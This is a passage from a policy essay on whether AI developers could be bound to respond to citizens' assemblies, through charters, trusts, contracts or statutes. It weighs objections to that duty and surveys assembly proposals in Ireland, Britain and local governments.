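A company could instead write the duty into its charter. Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over that balance, so an assembly's members would have no standing. A trust with power over the board would be better placed to enforce the duty. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. Such a trust could tell directors to answer an assembly and ask to see confidential reasons. The public would still learn little, because trustees also have to keep the company's secrets.

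If the company signed a contract with an outside body, that body would enforce it. The contract could set a deadline, require the company to deposit money that it loses if it is late, give assembly members a right to bring a claim, and name somebody to check the company's reasons. But an organiser who hopes for another commission next year will hesitate to sue, so its funding should come in advance, as the Oversight Board's does.

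A contract also offers the best way to handle secrets. Suppose an assembly recommends that a chatbot always tell users which rule made it refuse a request, and the developer declines because this would help people get round its safeguards. That reason is plausible for a rule about nerve agents and much less so for one about celebrity gossip, but outsiders can't test it without seeing how the safeguards work. The contract could let a checker read the developer's full reasons and publish a short verdict on whether they justify rejecting the recommendation, and for which rules. It could also require the developer to release the full reasons once they no longer needed to be secret, for example when it retired the model.

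Developers have recently agreed to roughly this kind of access for safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its systems. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Landemore and Tang object that the labs themselves engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. The same objection would apply if a developer chose who checks its replies to an assembly, so the assembly's organisers should choose the checker.

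Confidentiality should matter less often than companies might suggest. OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting, and it could explain that without revealing anything secret.

A statute could bind developers that would never volunteer to respond. A regulator could fine a company for failing to respond, and a court could review the company's reasons, though probably as lightly as European judges review the Commission's. Legislators have also found ways to handle confidential information. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI developers, as enacted, lets them redact parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

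Meta's record suggests that a law can bring about disclosures that recommendations alone do not, but only where the law applies. In its ruling on the suspension of Donald Trump, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta eventually marked the recommendation as complete, citing reports it produces under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover EU member states and did not give users elsewhere the same breakdown.

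In the United States, courts might strike down a statutory duty to respond. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that California had probably violated free speech by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to justify a chatbot's rules on political topics looks similar. There is also good reason for free speech protection here, because a government that convenes the assembly, writes its question and fines the company for a poor answer could influence what chatbots tell people about the government.

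### The case against

Staff who train models know things that 100 residents cannot learn in a few weekends, such as whether a model will follow a given rule reliably. This is a strong reason not to make recommendations binding, but a weak argument against a duty to reply, because a developer that knows a proposal won't work can say so. Staff expertise is also mostly about what is possible, and it gives engineers no special authority on whether a chatbot should volunteer moral commentary on polygyny. The harder problem is that members would learn about the technology largely from the company they were advising, so an assembly would need independent experts with enough access to contradict the company's staff.

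Speed is a more serious objection. The average assembly in the OECD's database took 17 weeks, and a 60-day reply would bring the total to about six months, excluding recruitment. That is too slow for deciding whether to release a model next week but fast enough for model behaviour rules, since OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec 14 months after publishing the results of its large public exercise. Ovadya and colleagues concede that democratic processes can be very slow but think better methods could shorten them. They also suggest that a binding decision could apply for a set period, such as two years, which would stop old recommendations from governing new technology.

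It is also unclear whose assembly a developer should respond to. A town council answers to its town, but a chatbot's users live almost everywhere and disagree about religion, sex and politics. An assembly of Americans has no better claim to set rules for Kenyans than a company in San Francisco has, so Lafont's objection to obeying people one did not choose is stronger here than in any town. A duty to respond would handle this better than a binding rule, because a developer could receive conflicting advice from several countries and explain what it did with each set. But the developer could also commission many assemblies and rely on whichever one agreed with it.

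Some critics would leave the choice to individual users. Ovadya and colleagues largely agree, and reserve public processes mainly for decisions that affect third parties, that people cannot easily escape, and that matter enough to justify the cost. By that test, an assembly should not decide how chatty a model is by default. Rules on mass political persuasion are better suited to an assembly, because a voter who never uses a chatbot can still receive leaflets written by one.

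Shareholders might object to the expense, particularly if competitors consult nobody. Ovadya and colleagues reply that public trust is worth money to a company. That is probably true after a scandal, but it gives a developer little reason to bind itself beforehand. A law that covered all large developers would remove the competitive disadvantage, at least within the market it governed.

### Who is asking for assemblies on AI

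In Ireland, the parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly on the subject in its second interim report, on 9 June 2026. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, who belongs to one of the governing parties, said the government "must" set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He is a backbencher, so his statement does not commit ministers.

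If the government agreed, the usual Irish procedure would presumably apply. According to the Institute for Government, Irish ministers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, though their promise to the biodiversity assembly did not go that far. Delay would be the greater worry, since the government took almost three years to answer the drugs assembly's report. At that pace, an AI assembly reporting at the end of 2027 would get its reply in the autumn of 2030.

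In the United Kingdom, the campaign group Assemble runs its own assembly, the House of the People, without waiting for the government to set one up. Its first sitting brought 85 people to London for three days in July 2025. Organisers drew them from more than a thousand lottery applicants, according to the House of the People's *The People's Charter*. Members voted for taxes on wealth, an end to arms sales to Israel and a law to protect future generations. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that the organisers planned a second sitting, with different members, in Liverpool in February 2026. The House of the People now also has an "AI Sitting" with its own charter.

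No public authority commissioned either sitting, so none owes the members a reply. The German climate assembly of 2021 had no public commission either, and Pfeffer found that it changed no decisions. Ministers could also dismiss this assembly more easily, because choosing members by lottery doesn't make the programme neutral, even if it makes them representative, and the first sitting's organisers set out to "demand change" on inequality, war and climate.

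Other British proposals are directed at the state. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a now-closed UK Parliament petition, called for the government to enact everything the assembly proposed, which would be L3 on the Ovadya scale. Petitions themselves carry a small duty to respond, because the government answers any that reach 10,000 signatures. In 2026 researchers at Edinburgh called for a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. No minister appears to have promised to create one or to answer its advice.

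British ministers have been late even where they do owe an answer on AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for new legislation on 14 September, and the government had two months to respond. Three days after the deadline, the government had still not published a reply.

Internationally, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to embed community assemblies and global deliberation in talks on AI governance. Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would prefer to catch the stag together but leaves to chase a hare once he doubts the others. Labs and governments could slow down together if each could verify that the others were doing so and a witness they all trusted confirmed it. The assembly would be that witness because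 it is independent of both, but its independence also means that nobody would have to respond to it. Amodei and Altman have promised to give evaluators access, but that promise does not commit them to respond to an assembly's recommendations.

Local governments have held assemblies on their own use of AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In the Liverpool City Region, an assembly of 59 residents wrote 11 principles for the use of public data, with backing from the mayor's AI initiative, according to the University of Liverpool. A county can decide whether its clerks may use a chatbot to draft letters, so it could accept each of the 35 proposals or reject it with a reason that residents could check.
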